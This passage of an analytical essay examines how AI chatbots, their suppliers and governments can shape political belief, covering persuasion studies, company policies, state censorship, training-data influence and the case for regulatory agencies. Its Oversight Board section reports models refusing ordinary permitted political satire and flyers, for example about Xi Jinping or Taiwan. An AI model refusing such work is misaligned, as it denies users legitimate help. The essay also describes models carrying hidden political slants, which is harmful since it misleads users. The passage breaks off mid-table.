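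The philosopher Robin McKenna accepts much of the sceptics' case but is still worried. In his draft paper *Sophistry on Steroids?*, he argues that people are harder to fool than alarmists suppose, because they look for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy. He doubts that AI will ever be much more persuasive than humans. The 2026 experiments count against that doubt, at least for text conversations between strangers, but his main argument doesn't depend on it.

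McKenna considers a favourable case, in which the owners of a chatbot believe their conclusions and use it to give people genuine reasons. Nobody can work out every argument on every question alone, so people depend on a shared stock, which he calls the "marketplace of arguments". They think well only if that stock fairly represents the different sides. Adding to it used to take time and labour, and AI removes both limits. But only a few companies have the enormous resources needed to build a leading model. Those companies could decide the balance of arguments on almost any question, even if they had the best intentions and made no bad arguments.

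This is power over belief in almost exactly the sense used here, and it doesn't require tricking anyone. The weaker premise is that only a few companies can take part. In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues had a small, freely available model, of a kind that can run on a laptop, write at least a dozen candidates for each reply. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, chose the one most likely to change the user's mind. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, making it at least as persuasive as the 2024 version of GPT-4o. A small group could therefore have a very persuasive chatbot, provided it had the conversations to train on, though it would still have to find people to talk to.

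### The users or the suppliers

A campaign has to find voters, reach them and hold their attention, but the company behind a popular chatbot already has its users' attention. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If the effect of one conversation fades within months, the company also has the best chance of renewing it. Doubts about how many people AI persuasion can reach are therefore much less reassuring about chatbot companies than about campaigns and foreign propagandists.

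Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could strengthen those who are already powerful. The first is that the corporations, campaigns and states with the most money could get the best systems and put them in front of the most people. They could also replace human persuaders outright, such as the canvassers in these experiments, who cost £140 an hour. The 2025 results suggest that money buys a fairly modest advantage in skill, because larger models are only slightly more persuasive and a small model can catch up. Private tuning methods might increase that advantage, but the clearest benefit of money is still a larger audience.

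Suppliers can also give one side an advantage, even if every user has equal access. Suppose both sides in a referendum rent the same model at the same price. It makes 37 claims in a conversation for the Yes campaign, but for the No campaign it makes only a dozen and adds that the question is complicated. In the experiments, slowing the AI to human speed and length cut its claims by about that much and reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. If the number of claims explains that reduction, the supplier has given the Yes campaign a considerable advantage without lying or refusing a customer.

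A developer might change a model's political influence without knowing it. OpenAI's retuning of GPT-4o also made the model considerably less accurate, and there is no sign that anyone meant to change its influence on British politics. The models that made more errors when arguing for right-wing candidates hadn't been instructed to do so either. A conservative campaign that relied on them would have had more mistakes to explain than its opponents, but the errors might not have made it less persuasive, since listeners rarely noticed them.

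Hackenburg and colleagues also describe two possible benefits. Cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists who cannot afford canvassers to compete with richer rivals. And since AI persuades largely by supplying information, it could leave citizens better informed. The first benefit seems plausible where both sides can use a capable model and the supplier treats them alike. The second depends on what the AI replaces. Some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, others were much less accurate, and much ordinary campaigning is selective or misleading. A voter might learn more from a chatbot than from an attack advertisement, but perhaps not more than from a decent newspaper. People may also be unable to absorb 37 claims in a quarter of an hour.

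The most useful data for training a persuasive model is a large set of conversations, each labelled with how much it changed someone's mind. The UK AI Security Institute does not let the 2026 team share most of its transcripts, partly for privacy and partly because outsiders could use them to train such a model. This restriction is sensible, but it also means that a government body keeps data that activists and small charities cannot get.

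### What suppliers have already decided

Because listeners are bad at spotting false claims, Hackenburg and colleagues expect the accuracy of AI persuasion to depend mostly on the people who build and run the models. Some of those people have written down how they intend to use that power.

OpenAI once treated persuasion as a potentially catastrophic risk. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, a set of safety rules published in 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act on their own. Under those rules, OpenAI could not release a model that still scored "high" on any of these risks after safeguards. In the same year its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he expected superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks. It said it would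 deal with the risk through its Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

There is a reasonable case for the change, since a two-point shift in support for a candidate does much less harm than a nerve agent. But the change replaced a test that could have stopped a release with rules that apply after it. The ban on campaigning also restricts only OpenAI's customers, not OpenAI's own influence over the answers. The 2025 Model Spec allowed general political persuasion but ruled out content that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group. Judging by the 2025 experiments, that rule restricts a technique that adds less than a point and permits the most effective one, which is supplying many apparent facts. A company might still want such a rule, because targeting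 a person's weaknesses can be wrong even when it doesn't persuade them.

Google DeepMind moved the other way in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets levels of capability at which the company is supposed to apply stronger safeguards. A model reaches the new level if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm on a large scale. The companion chatbot in the invented case might qualify if enough people used it, but a slanted model used for ordinary campaigning probably would not. Google DeepMind itself decides what counts as substantial, severe or high-stakes.

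Anthropic's constitution, a January 2026 document on how its Claude models should think and behave, covers both the user's independence and the concentration of power. Anthropic wants Claude to help people reason for themselves and to avoid fostering unhealthy dependence. It treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign, which is close to Susser and colleagues' test of hidden influence. It also acknowledges that, because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society more than an individual doing the same. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, gain illegitimate control over society, which shows that the company has at least seen the problem. But Anthropic also writes the constitution, trains the model on it and can change it, and users can't easily check how well the training worked.

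McKenna expects rules of this sort to become politically contested too, because people who disagree about a vaccine will also disagree about whether a chatbot that recommends it is informing the public. When a company publishes its rules, critics can at least dispute them before something goes wrong, which they can't do when the instructions are hidden.

That happened at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in May 2025. Its chatbot Grok, which answers questions on the social network X, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions early on 14 May. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its internal policies. The company promised to publish Grok's instructions, stop employees from changing them without review, and set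 up round-the-clock monitoring.

No experiment measured how the altered Grok affected its readers' opinions, and its remarks were so out of place that they may have persuaded hardly anyone. But one person with access was able to change what a widely used chatbot told the public about a political question, and the company's checks did not stop it. Users noticed because Grok raised the subject when they had asked about something else. If the instruction had applied only to people who asked about South Africa, and had told Grok to give them thirty selected facts, it might have lasted much longer. Publishing the instructions helps against that kind of change, but not against a change in the model's tuning.

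## How states can use AI to shape belief

In May 2025, one person with access to Grok's instructions changed what it told the public. A government has more ways to make a similar change. It could run its own persuasive chatbot, order or informally pressure companies to alter theirs, or put so much text online that models learn from it. It could also read what citizens tell their chatbots. This wouldn't change the chatbots' answers, but it would show the government what people think and might make them careful about what they ask.

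| Route | What the state needs | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading citizens directly | A capable model and an audience | An official chatbot, but not its instructions; covert accounts only if someone exposes them |
| Ordering what models may say | Legal power over the supplier | The published rule, but seldom the full list of forbidden subjects |
| Pressing suppliers informally | Something the supplier wants or fears | Usually nothing, unless one side talks |
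| Filling the text that models learn from | A large supply of free, repetitive text | The text, but not its effect on a model |
| Reading citizens' conversations | Access to the supplier's records | Very little, apart from totals that some suppliers publish |

### Persuading citizens directly

A ministry could tell a model to argue for a pension reform by supplying a lot of information, the instruction that worked best in the persuasion experiments. The model would be cheap. Reaching an audience is the expensive part for most campaigns, but a government already has websites that people must visit to pay tax or renew a passport, and many governments also have broadcasters.

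Covert campaigns have had more trouble reaching an audience. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had closed accounts that influence operations based in Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used to generate posts and comments. It saw no sign that its models had meaningfully increased the operations' audiences. Most of these operations targeted foreigners, so they are only a rough guide to what a state could do at home.

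An official chatbot is also less likely to persuade a government's opponents, because they already expect it to be biased. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a warning of political bias made ChatGPT less persuasive. A private company's chatbot doesn't carry the government's name, which gives a government good reason to prefer influencing the chatbots people already use.

### Ordering what models may say

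China has the most developed rules. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold the "core socialist values". The measures forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image, or promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, as well as obscenity and false information. A service that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. The stated aims are to develop the technology in a healthy way and to protect national security, the public interest and citizens' rights. Critics say the measures extend the Communist Party's censorship to a new medium. The twelve official values include democracy and freedom as well as patriotism and harmony, so the officials who apply the rule decide what it means.

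A technical document that a Chinese national standards committee issued in February 2024 sets a test for AI models. The supplier must compile at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system, history and heroes. In the test, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer, so a model that avoids politics altogether would fail.

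Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) describes two reports from February 2026 which suggest that Chinese models promote Beijing's views, often subtly. Early reports on DeepSeek, a Chinese supplier, were mostly about its model's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre or the detention of Uyghurs. For one of the February reports, researchers at the China Media Project pressed Alibaba's Qwen3 into setting out its internal parameters. That is weak evidence on its own, because models often invent explanations of their own behaviour.

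Turkey has used a court to block a chatbot's posts after they appeared. In July 2025, after a temporary loosening of its filters, Grok began answering Turkish users with profanities about politicians. On 9 July a court in Ankara blocked some of its posts. According to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025), the authorities said Grok had broken Turkish law by insulting President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and religious values. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) treats the decision as censorship, in a country that often blocks news sites and social networks.

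The order covered 50 posts. Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns* reports that a wider ban on Grok was issued during the same investigation but never carried out, and that a later order against Grok's X account cited national security. The public learned of the later order from EngelliWeb, a project of Turkey's Freedom of Expression Association that tracks internet bans. When IntelliNews' *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account* reported that order, the public did not yet know which court had issued it.

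Blocking individual posts works less well against a chatbot than against a newspaper, because a chatbot can write a new insult a minute later. For a lasting effect, a state has to require changes to the model, as China's rules do, or give the supplier a reason to make them.

### Pressing suppliers without an order

In February 2024 an Indian user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies that way. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior technology minister, said publicly that the answer broke Indian internet rules and criminal law. On 1 March, weeks before a general election, his ministry told platforms in an advisory that they needed the government's "explicit permission" before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still being tested, and that their systems must not threaten the integrity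 of the election.

The ministry said it wanted to protect users and the vote from untested systems. Critics saw a licensing scheme that no statute authorized, apparently prompted by an unwelcome answer about the prime minister. The government said the advisory was not legally binding, but asked companies to report what they had done to comply. On 15 March it issued a new version that kept the requirement to label unreliable models and dropped the requirement to get permission.

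Three days before that, Google had announced that Gemini would restrict its answers about the Indian election. It had already announced similar limits for other elections, including the American one, so it may well have done the same if the minister had said nothing. People outside the company can't tell whether the pressure had any effect, which is the usual difficulty with informal pressure. Courts in some countries limit such pressure, but someone must first bring them evidence.

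The American government has used its purchasing power instead. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of the "ideological dogmas" that models must not favour. The order's stated reason is reliability, and one of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in its pictures. Google suspended Gemini's images of people in February 2024 over a similar problem.

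The order is fairly mild as written. It says that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. It lets developers build in ideological judgements if the user asks for them or can readily find out about them, a condition close to Susser and colleagues' test for hidden influence. Suppliers can meet this condition by disclosing a model's instructions or specifications. Critics such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, object that the government is using its contracts to push its own politics into everyone's AI. Although the order requires neutrality, the ideas it singles out as dogma are those of the president's opponents.

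How much this affects people outside government depends on whether suppliers keep a separate model for federal customers. A hidden instruction written for one customer need not affect anyone else. But if a supplier retunes the model it sells to everyone, a contract clause can change the chatbot the public uses, even though no rule applies to the public.

### Filling the text that models learn from

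A government can also influence a supplier that it has no power over and has never contacted. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) provides the best evidence of this. It reports six studies, most of them about China, and focuses on state-coordinated media, meaning news that a government has scripted or selected, whoever publishes it.

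The researchers first compared the nearly 190 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a free collection of web text that developers can use to train models, with two sets of state-coordinated news. One set had 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts, some of them in commercial papers. The other had 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app for teaching Xi Jinping Thought. About 3.1 million of the CulturaX documents, or 1.64%, shared enough five-word sequences with the state-coordinated news that people who compared the texts generally suspected copying. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%.

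The 1.64% amounts to about 41 times as many documents as the collection contains from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison slightly overstates the difference, because it counts state-coordinated text copied to any website but only those Wikipedia pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the team searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, state-coordinated text was still 12 times as common. Only 12% of the documents matching state-coordinated text came from a known government or news site, so a supplier that blocked all those sites would miss most of the material.

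As far as outsiders know, OpenAI and Anthropic don't train their models on CulturaX. To find out whether those models had been trained on text from state-coordinated media, the team chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of it, gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether it produced the rest. Five commercial models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they did for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The models were therefore probably trained on the phrases, but the test doesn't show that the phrases changed their answers.

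The third study tested that directly, using copies of Llama 2, a freely available Meta model originally trained on little Chinese text. The team further trained one copy on Chinese articles the government had scripted, another on other state-controlled Chinese news on similar subjects from the same years, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. All three became more favourable to the Chinese government, but the scripted news had the strongest effect. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original answered yes, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China "is a democratic country".

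The researchers chose the training text for each copy, so this result is causal. It is the only one of the six that shows state-coordinated text changing a model's answers. But the experiment used a small model under unusual conditions. The researchers trained the copies on the Chinese articles last, and later training tends to influence a model more. A commercial model is trained on such text among trillions of other words, and its supplier then tunes it extensively. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how closely their procedure resembles commercial training.

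The extra training affected answers in Chinese more than answers in most other languages, although some of the effect carried over, especially into Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese. The team could therefore look for the same influence in models they could not retrain by comparing answers across languages. They asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, translated the answers to hide which was which, and had nine research assistants pick the answer more favorable to the subject. The assistants picked the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for other questions. With an AI model as the judge, the figures for China ranged from 69% for Claude Sonnet to 88% for the larger Claude Opus.

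This was also an experiment, and it shows that the language of the question changes the answer, but not that state media is the reason. Chinese speakers might write more warmly about China even without state influence. The pattern did extend to questions about Russia and North Korea in several of the models, but not to questions about Britain or the United States, which fits the state-media explanation better than the idea that Chinese text is more favourable in general. The measure records which answer is more favourable but not by how much, so answers in one language could win every comparison by being only slightly warmer. The English answer is also not necessarily the accurate one.

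The fifth study repeated the comparison with real people's questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, taken from a collection of ChatGPT conversations and two Chinese question-and-answer sites, and found the same result. In half of the sampled ChatGPT conversations about Chinese politics, people asked it to write something for them, such as a school essay or a document for work. Only 30% wanted information or an opinion. Some of that writing presumably ends up online, where it can become training data for later models.

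Finally, the team looked at 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. They asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in that language and in English. The less free the country's press, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour its government compared with the answers in English. In countries with the freest press, the two languages gave similar results, or the local one was slightly more critical. This is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways, including how much their people write online and what they dare to write. The result held in several checks, such as replacing English with Spanish or Chinese as the comparison. Waight and colleagues admit that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six studies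 together. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how much of the slant in a commercial model comes from state text and how much from the absence of criticism that censors removed.

The models in the paper were old by the time it came out, so the team reran parts of the work on newer ones and put the results on a website. One page, *Model Audit*, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine still answered more favourably about China when asked in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the smallest gap because its English answers were already strongly favourable to China. A test that compares languages can miss a model whose supplier has slanted it in all of them, so the team added *Cross-Model Audit*, which compares the models with one another in the same language. In that comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages.

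The reruns also found the link with press freedom, according to Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the same researchers. But the reruns left out questions that a model refused to answer, which the paper had counted. *Cross-National Audit* gives refusal rates of 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 2.5% for GPT-5.5. The newer models also completed more of the state-coordinated phrases, though some of the increase may come from differences in the test setup. *Memorization Evidence* explains that these models were explicitly told to continue the text without comment and had more room to do so, unlike the older ones.

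Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been unintentional. Governments wrote for their own citizens, and AI suppliers collected the text because it was plentiful and free. Now that the effect is public, a government could try to produce it deliberately, and some may have started already. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, argued in March 2025 that a pro-Russian network called Pravda was publishing millions of articles mainly so that chatbots would pick them up.

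States can influence chatbots that search the web more quickly, because they don't have to wait for the next round of training. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from a Washington think tank that campaigns against authoritarian governments, points out that many Western newspapers charge readers and block AI companies' crawlers, while state media is free. Chatbots therefore often send users to state media. Users can at least see these links and judge the source. A claim that a model learned in training has no link, so a reader who would distrust it in a government newspaper may accept it from a chatbot.

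The same mechanism can also serve the public. In a smaller study, Waight and colleagues found signs that official vaccination schedules influence models' answers in much the same way, and most people would want a chatbot to give their country's schedule correctly. A state can influence models this way without any power over AI companies, so a law limiting what officials may demand of those companies would not prevent it.

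### Refusals that cross borders

Restrictions in one country may also affect what people elsewhere can get a model to write. The Oversight Board, which rules on disputed posts on Facebook and Instagram and is funded by Meta through an independent trust, looked for signs of this in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026). Researchers tested ten models from six suppliers, including Meta, by sending questions in English from Australia, where neither Thai nor Chinese law applies. Most of the computers that answered were in the United States.

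Two of the seven requests asked for political criticism, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical limerick. The targets were leaders and institutions in five places that punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). On average, the models refused 34% of these requests when the target was in a restrictive place and 14% when it was in a permissive one. Refusal rates for the other five requests, which asked for opinions or for material about violence, hardly differed between the two groups.

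Refusal rates varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of the requests about permissive places and 59% of those about restrictive ones. Llama 4 Maverick refused none of the first group and 30% of the second, while Grok 4 Fast refused none in either. For the Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI models, the report's text and one of its tables give conflicting rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump but refused every request for one against Xi Jinping, saying it could not write such a flyer about any political leader.

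The Oversight Board can't say why this happens. A government may have pressured a supplier, the training text may contain little criticism of the Thai king, or a supplier may have tuned its model to avoid putting anyone in danger. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy when it refused, but a model's account of its own reasons is unreliable. Local law can't explain why Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 47.5% for the other permissive places, because nobody in Taiwan goes to prison for mocking the president. The model may have learned to treat Taiwan as a sensitive subject, perhaps because so much writing about Taiwan concerns its dispute with China.

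Models were also cautious when giving opinions. When they said there was no good reason to protest against a restrictive government, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive governments. Warning about risk is sensible when the user is in Riyadh, but it is of little use to someone planning a march in Brisbane.

DeepSeek's models look more like the product of a rule. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave a clear opinion about a Chinese leader or institution 60 times, and every one was favourable. It was running on an American cloud service with the extra content filters switched off, so the slant was in the model itself. Anyone who builds a product on that model, in any country, also gets the slant.

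These findings come from two kinds of request about ten places, and the researchers queried the models directly rather than through the apps most people use. The Oversight Board estimates that the odds of a refusal were nearly nine times as high for restrictive places as for the others, with a plausible range from about three to 27, so the gap is unlikely to be chance but its size is very uncertain. The Board wants suppliers to disclose government requests that affect their models and to tell users when a legal restriction has shaped an answer. Disclosure would expose government orders and some informal pressure, but it would not address tendencies that a model learned from its training text, since the supplier may not know about them either.

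### Reading citizens' conversations

People tell chatbots about their debts, their illnesses and political doubts they might not mention to a neighbour. Suppliers usually store these conversations for at least a while. A state needs a legal demand, a willing supplier or a successful break-in to read them. China's 2023 measures require suppliers that discover illegal activity by users, which in China includes inciting subversion, to keep the records and report it. In the United States, investigators generally need a warrant or another legal order to obtain conversations, and the user may never find out that they were read. OpenAI publishes the number of requests it receives.

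Such records would be more useful for finding out what the public thinks than for tailoring propaganda, because personal details barely helped the models persuade people in the experiments on British voters. Dubarle's governing machine had to estimate public opinion from averages. With these records, a ministry could see which objections to a pension reform keep coming up, who raises them, and which of its own arguments people repeat with approval.

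Surveillance can change behaviour even when nobody reads what it collects. Someone who suspects that officials see his questions to a chatbot may not ask about a banned party or a strike, and so never sees the arguments it would have given him. A government may therefore benefit from people knowing that it could be watching, whereas a covert persuader or an official who phones a supplier usually wants to stay hidden.

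A government may also have a good reason to ask for the records. In the invented case, the election agency's inspectors needed the conversations to prove that the companion chatbot was exploiting its users' fears. They would also have learned from those conversations what each user was afraid of and, in many cases, how that person meant to vote.

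## The argument that protection creates a new danger

The invented agency's access to voters' conversations is one example of what critics of protective powers regard as a general problem. Whatever equips an agency to stop manipulation also makes it useful to a government that wants to influence belief. Set out in steps, their argument is:

1. Unchecked AI persuasion does serious harm.
2. Preventing that harm requires an authority that decides which influence is illegitimate.
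3. An authority that decides this has power over belief.
4. Capture of such a power is likely enough to matter.
5. Protection therefore exchanges one danger for another.

Premise 1 comes mainly from people who want protection, and the argument is addressed to them, since anyone who rejects the premise has no reason to set up the agency. The conclusion is more modest than it sounds, because almost any protection creates some new danger. A fire service, for example, sends heavy vehicles through town at speed. People accept the exchange when the new danger is smaller than the old one. To show that a country should do without the agency, critics have to show that the exchange is bad, which depends on the size of the two dangers.

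### Small effects and serious harm

Premise 1 looks weakest in politics. McKenna points out that political campaigns usually have little or no effect, and most of the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured faded within months. If AI persuasion is that weak, an agency would have little to prevent.

But those findings are averages, and the chatbot findings came from short conversations about public policy. They are weak evidence about the minority who talk to a companion chatbot for hours every day. Radsch (2026), in *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI*, notes that OpenAI and Character.AI, a supplier of companion chatbots, face more than a dozen lawsuits over serious harms, including deaths. Courts have yet to test most of these claims, but the alleged harms could occur without any shift in public opinion. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay written when GPT-3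 was current, finds no clear example of an easy way to influence people on a large scale, and suggests that persuaders have lacked time with each person. On that view, the right comparison for an AI companion is an opinionated and charismatic spouse, who may have much more influence than an advertisement.

Premise 1 is therefore fairly well supported for people who depend on a chatbot, but much less so for elections. Elections matter more to the critics' argument because a government has more to gain from controlling what voters hear about pensions than from controlling what a companion chatbot says to a lonely teenager.

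Small effects also make capture only somewhat less dangerous. An agency that controls a weak influence has less to abuse, but it can still suppress arguments. Although people's wariness of untrustworthy speakers, which McKenna stresses, helps them resist a bad argument they hear, it can't help them notice a good one that an official has removed. So someone who doubts that AI persuades very well has less reason to want the agency but nearly as much reason to fear it.

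### Rules that judge no content

The obvious reply to premise 2 is that many rules restrict persuasive systems without anyone deciding which influence is legitimate. Adam's Law, a recent Californian law on companion chatbots whose main requirements take effect in July 2027, contains some rules of this kind and some that do require such a decision. According to FIRE's *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem*, chatbots for minors must by default turn off push notifications and memory of earlier conversations, and limit use to two hours a day and one hour at a time. Only a parent can change these settings. An inspector could check all of them without reading any conversations.

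The same law requires suppliers to take reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery" of minors, and against chatbots claiming a special understanding of a child. FIRE, an American free-speech organization, asks how much praise is excessive and how much understanding is special. FIRE objects to the whole law, but this objection applies only to some provisions, and not to the two-hour rule, which is clear.

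Other proposals avoid judging content to different degrees. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, wants American courts to hold the companies accountable for real-world harms. Such a case starts with an injury, so the court doesn't need a general theory of manipulation, though it must still consider what the chatbot said. Radsch would separate the ownership of the main models from the platforms that distribute them, which requires no judgment about any answer. She would also impose a duty of loyalty, requiring a system that acts as someone's adviser or companion to serve that person rather than advertisers or the company. That rule is harder to apply neutrally. A judge can recognize disloyalty if the company took money to push a product. But if a chatbot tells a pensioner what he stands to lose from a reform, the judge would have to assess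 the content of the answer to decide whether the chatbot served him or frightened him.

Outside audits are another possibility. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026), who co-founded what became Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, warns that companies can withdraw voluntary access whenever they like. Facebook did this in 2021 when it suspended the accounts of New York University researchers studying its political advertising. Chatbots are even harder to study from outside because only the user and the company see a conversation. Belli thinks the most meaningful current rules on testing AI are the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, but both rely mainly on companies to assess themselves, with each company choosing the method and even defining the harmful behaviour.

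An auditor could check those results without any power to remove an answer, which is an advantage. But if the company no longer defines the harmful behaviour, an audit for manipulation would leave that disputed decision to the auditor, or to whichever public body appoints the auditor.

McKenna's doubts about suppliers' own rules also apply to laws, because people who agreed on conditions such as true premises and a fair balance between sides would still dispute whether a particular system met them. This is a strong argument against conditions on content, but it doesn't apply to time limits or ownership rules.

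So premise 2 is false as it stands, because a state can prevent some of the harm without an authority that judges influence. But much of the harm would remain. A two-hour limit may reduce a teenager's dependence on an AI companion, but it does nothing about a slanted political answer that takes a minute to read. And officials who never judge content can still choose which companies to inspect. A more defensible premise would be that preventing *most* of the harm requires such an authority.

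### Forbidding speech and supplying it

According to this objection, premise 3 is exaggerated, because real power over belief includes the ability to supply arguments. An agency that can only forbid speech cannot make anyone listen to the government. A ministry with its own chatbot, however, can present its case for the pension reform to every citizen who asks about a tax return. The second director in the invented case could not do that. He blocked one product, and its users could still read about their losses in a newspaper.

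The distinction is sound, but officials can still do a lot to shape opinion by removing arguments. Suppose a chatbot would normally give six arguments for a reform and six against it, and a rule about exploiting anxiety removes four of those against. The user now sees six arguments for the reform and two against. Officials have written nothing, but the effect is much the same as if they had added twelve arguments for the reform, since the ratio is three to one either way. If the number of claims matters as much as the persuasion experiments suggest, this imbalance could sway opinion.

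Banning bias also blurs the line between forbidding an answer and supplying one. Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, intends to act against AI companies if it considers ideological bias a deceptive practice. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, fears that this or any later administration could punish a company whose model it considered "too woke" or a source of misinformation. An official who calls an answer biased needs some idea of what an unbiased answer would be, and a company facing a penalty will want to find out what the official has in mind and follow it.

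Even so, an agency that must name one product, publish its reasons and hear the company's side first has some power over belief, but far less than a government that approves every model before release or runs the most popular one. Premise 3 is true if it means "some power", but it doesn't support the idea that all protective powers are equally dangerous.

### Courts, elections and the power to dismiss

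Democracies already entrust officials with dangerous powers. Police can arrest people, and tax inspectors can ruin a business. Courts and voters prevent most abuses of these powers, so a defender of the agency can reasonably ask why we should expect them to fail here, as premise 4 implies.

Courts need an order to review and someone to complain about it, and the second director's telephone call to the supplier produced neither. A court may also act too late. If a judge lifts an unlawful block a month after an election, voters can use the chatbot again, but they went without it during the campaign.

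Elections are a weaker check on abuses that affect what voters know. Voters can hear about tax inspectors harassing the opposition and punish the government. But if the agency influences what chatbots tell people about politics, it affects the information voters would use to detect and judge that abuse. Elections still provide some check because people also have newspapers, neighbours and their own pension statements, but that check weakens as more people rely on the systems the agency supervises.

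Legislatures have traditionally added another safeguard by making it hard for a government to dismiss the officials in charge. The FTC was a leading example in the United States. Its five commissioners served staggered seven-year terms, no more than three could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for a good reason such as neglect of duty. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed one commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, without such a reason. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he was entitled to do so, ending a 91-year-old precedent. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) describes the ruling as a major expansion of the president's control over bodies once seen as a check on his power.

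The legal reasoning applies well beyond one commissioner. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote that the FTC exercises executive power and "must therefore be controlled by the Chief Executive". *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) explains that, on the same day, the court found that the administration had failed to let a director of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, argue her case before Trump dismissed her. That ruling was narrow and offers little protection to an agency that polices AI.

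Some lawyers think the change makes abuse less likely, since an elected president at least answers to voters. Caruso (2026), in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, argues that the old rule created a class of officials who made policy, prosecuted companies and judged disputes "with no meaningful check on their power".

That is a respectable argument for bank fees or misleading price tags. It works badly for speech about the president, who has the most to gain from capturing the agency and can dismiss anyone there who resists. An independent commission can also serve a faction, whether an industry or a party whose members dominate it, but a president would have to win over several people with different terms and loyalties instead of replacing them. If the FTC pursues its reported plans on ideological bias, the president will be able to fire the commissioners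 who decide which answers are biased, and those answers are often about the president.

Some of the worst examples, however, involve no protective law, so critics of protective powers should be careful about using them as evidence. The Cato Institute says that in 2026 the administration imposed export controls on a leading AI company with little or no justification. Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force on AI, has said that the administration will probably do so again to a company that does not "cooperate". According to Cato, no specific statute limits these decisions, no published threshold defines when a company has failed in its duties, and the government need not publish its reasons. This is one side's account, but if it is right, a statute with clear limits could leave officials with less power than they have now.

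The chance of capture therefore depends on how legislators write the law, so premise 4 is true of some protective powers and false of others. Capture has happened, but we can't calculate a reliable yearly rate from past cases. "Likely enough" is also unclear until someone compares the chance of capture with the harm the agency would prevent.

### An invented calculation

Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that unchecked AI manipulation does a country 100 units of harm a year. A strong agency could remove 60% of that harm, leaving 40 units, but it would do 1,000 units of harm if a faction captured it. A 5% chance of capture each year adds an average of 50 units, for a total of 90. A narrower rule removes only 40% of the harm from manipulation, but it gives a faction much less to capture, so its capture would do 200 units of harm.

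| Arrangement | Yearly chance of capture | Remaining manipulation | Average cost of capture | Total |
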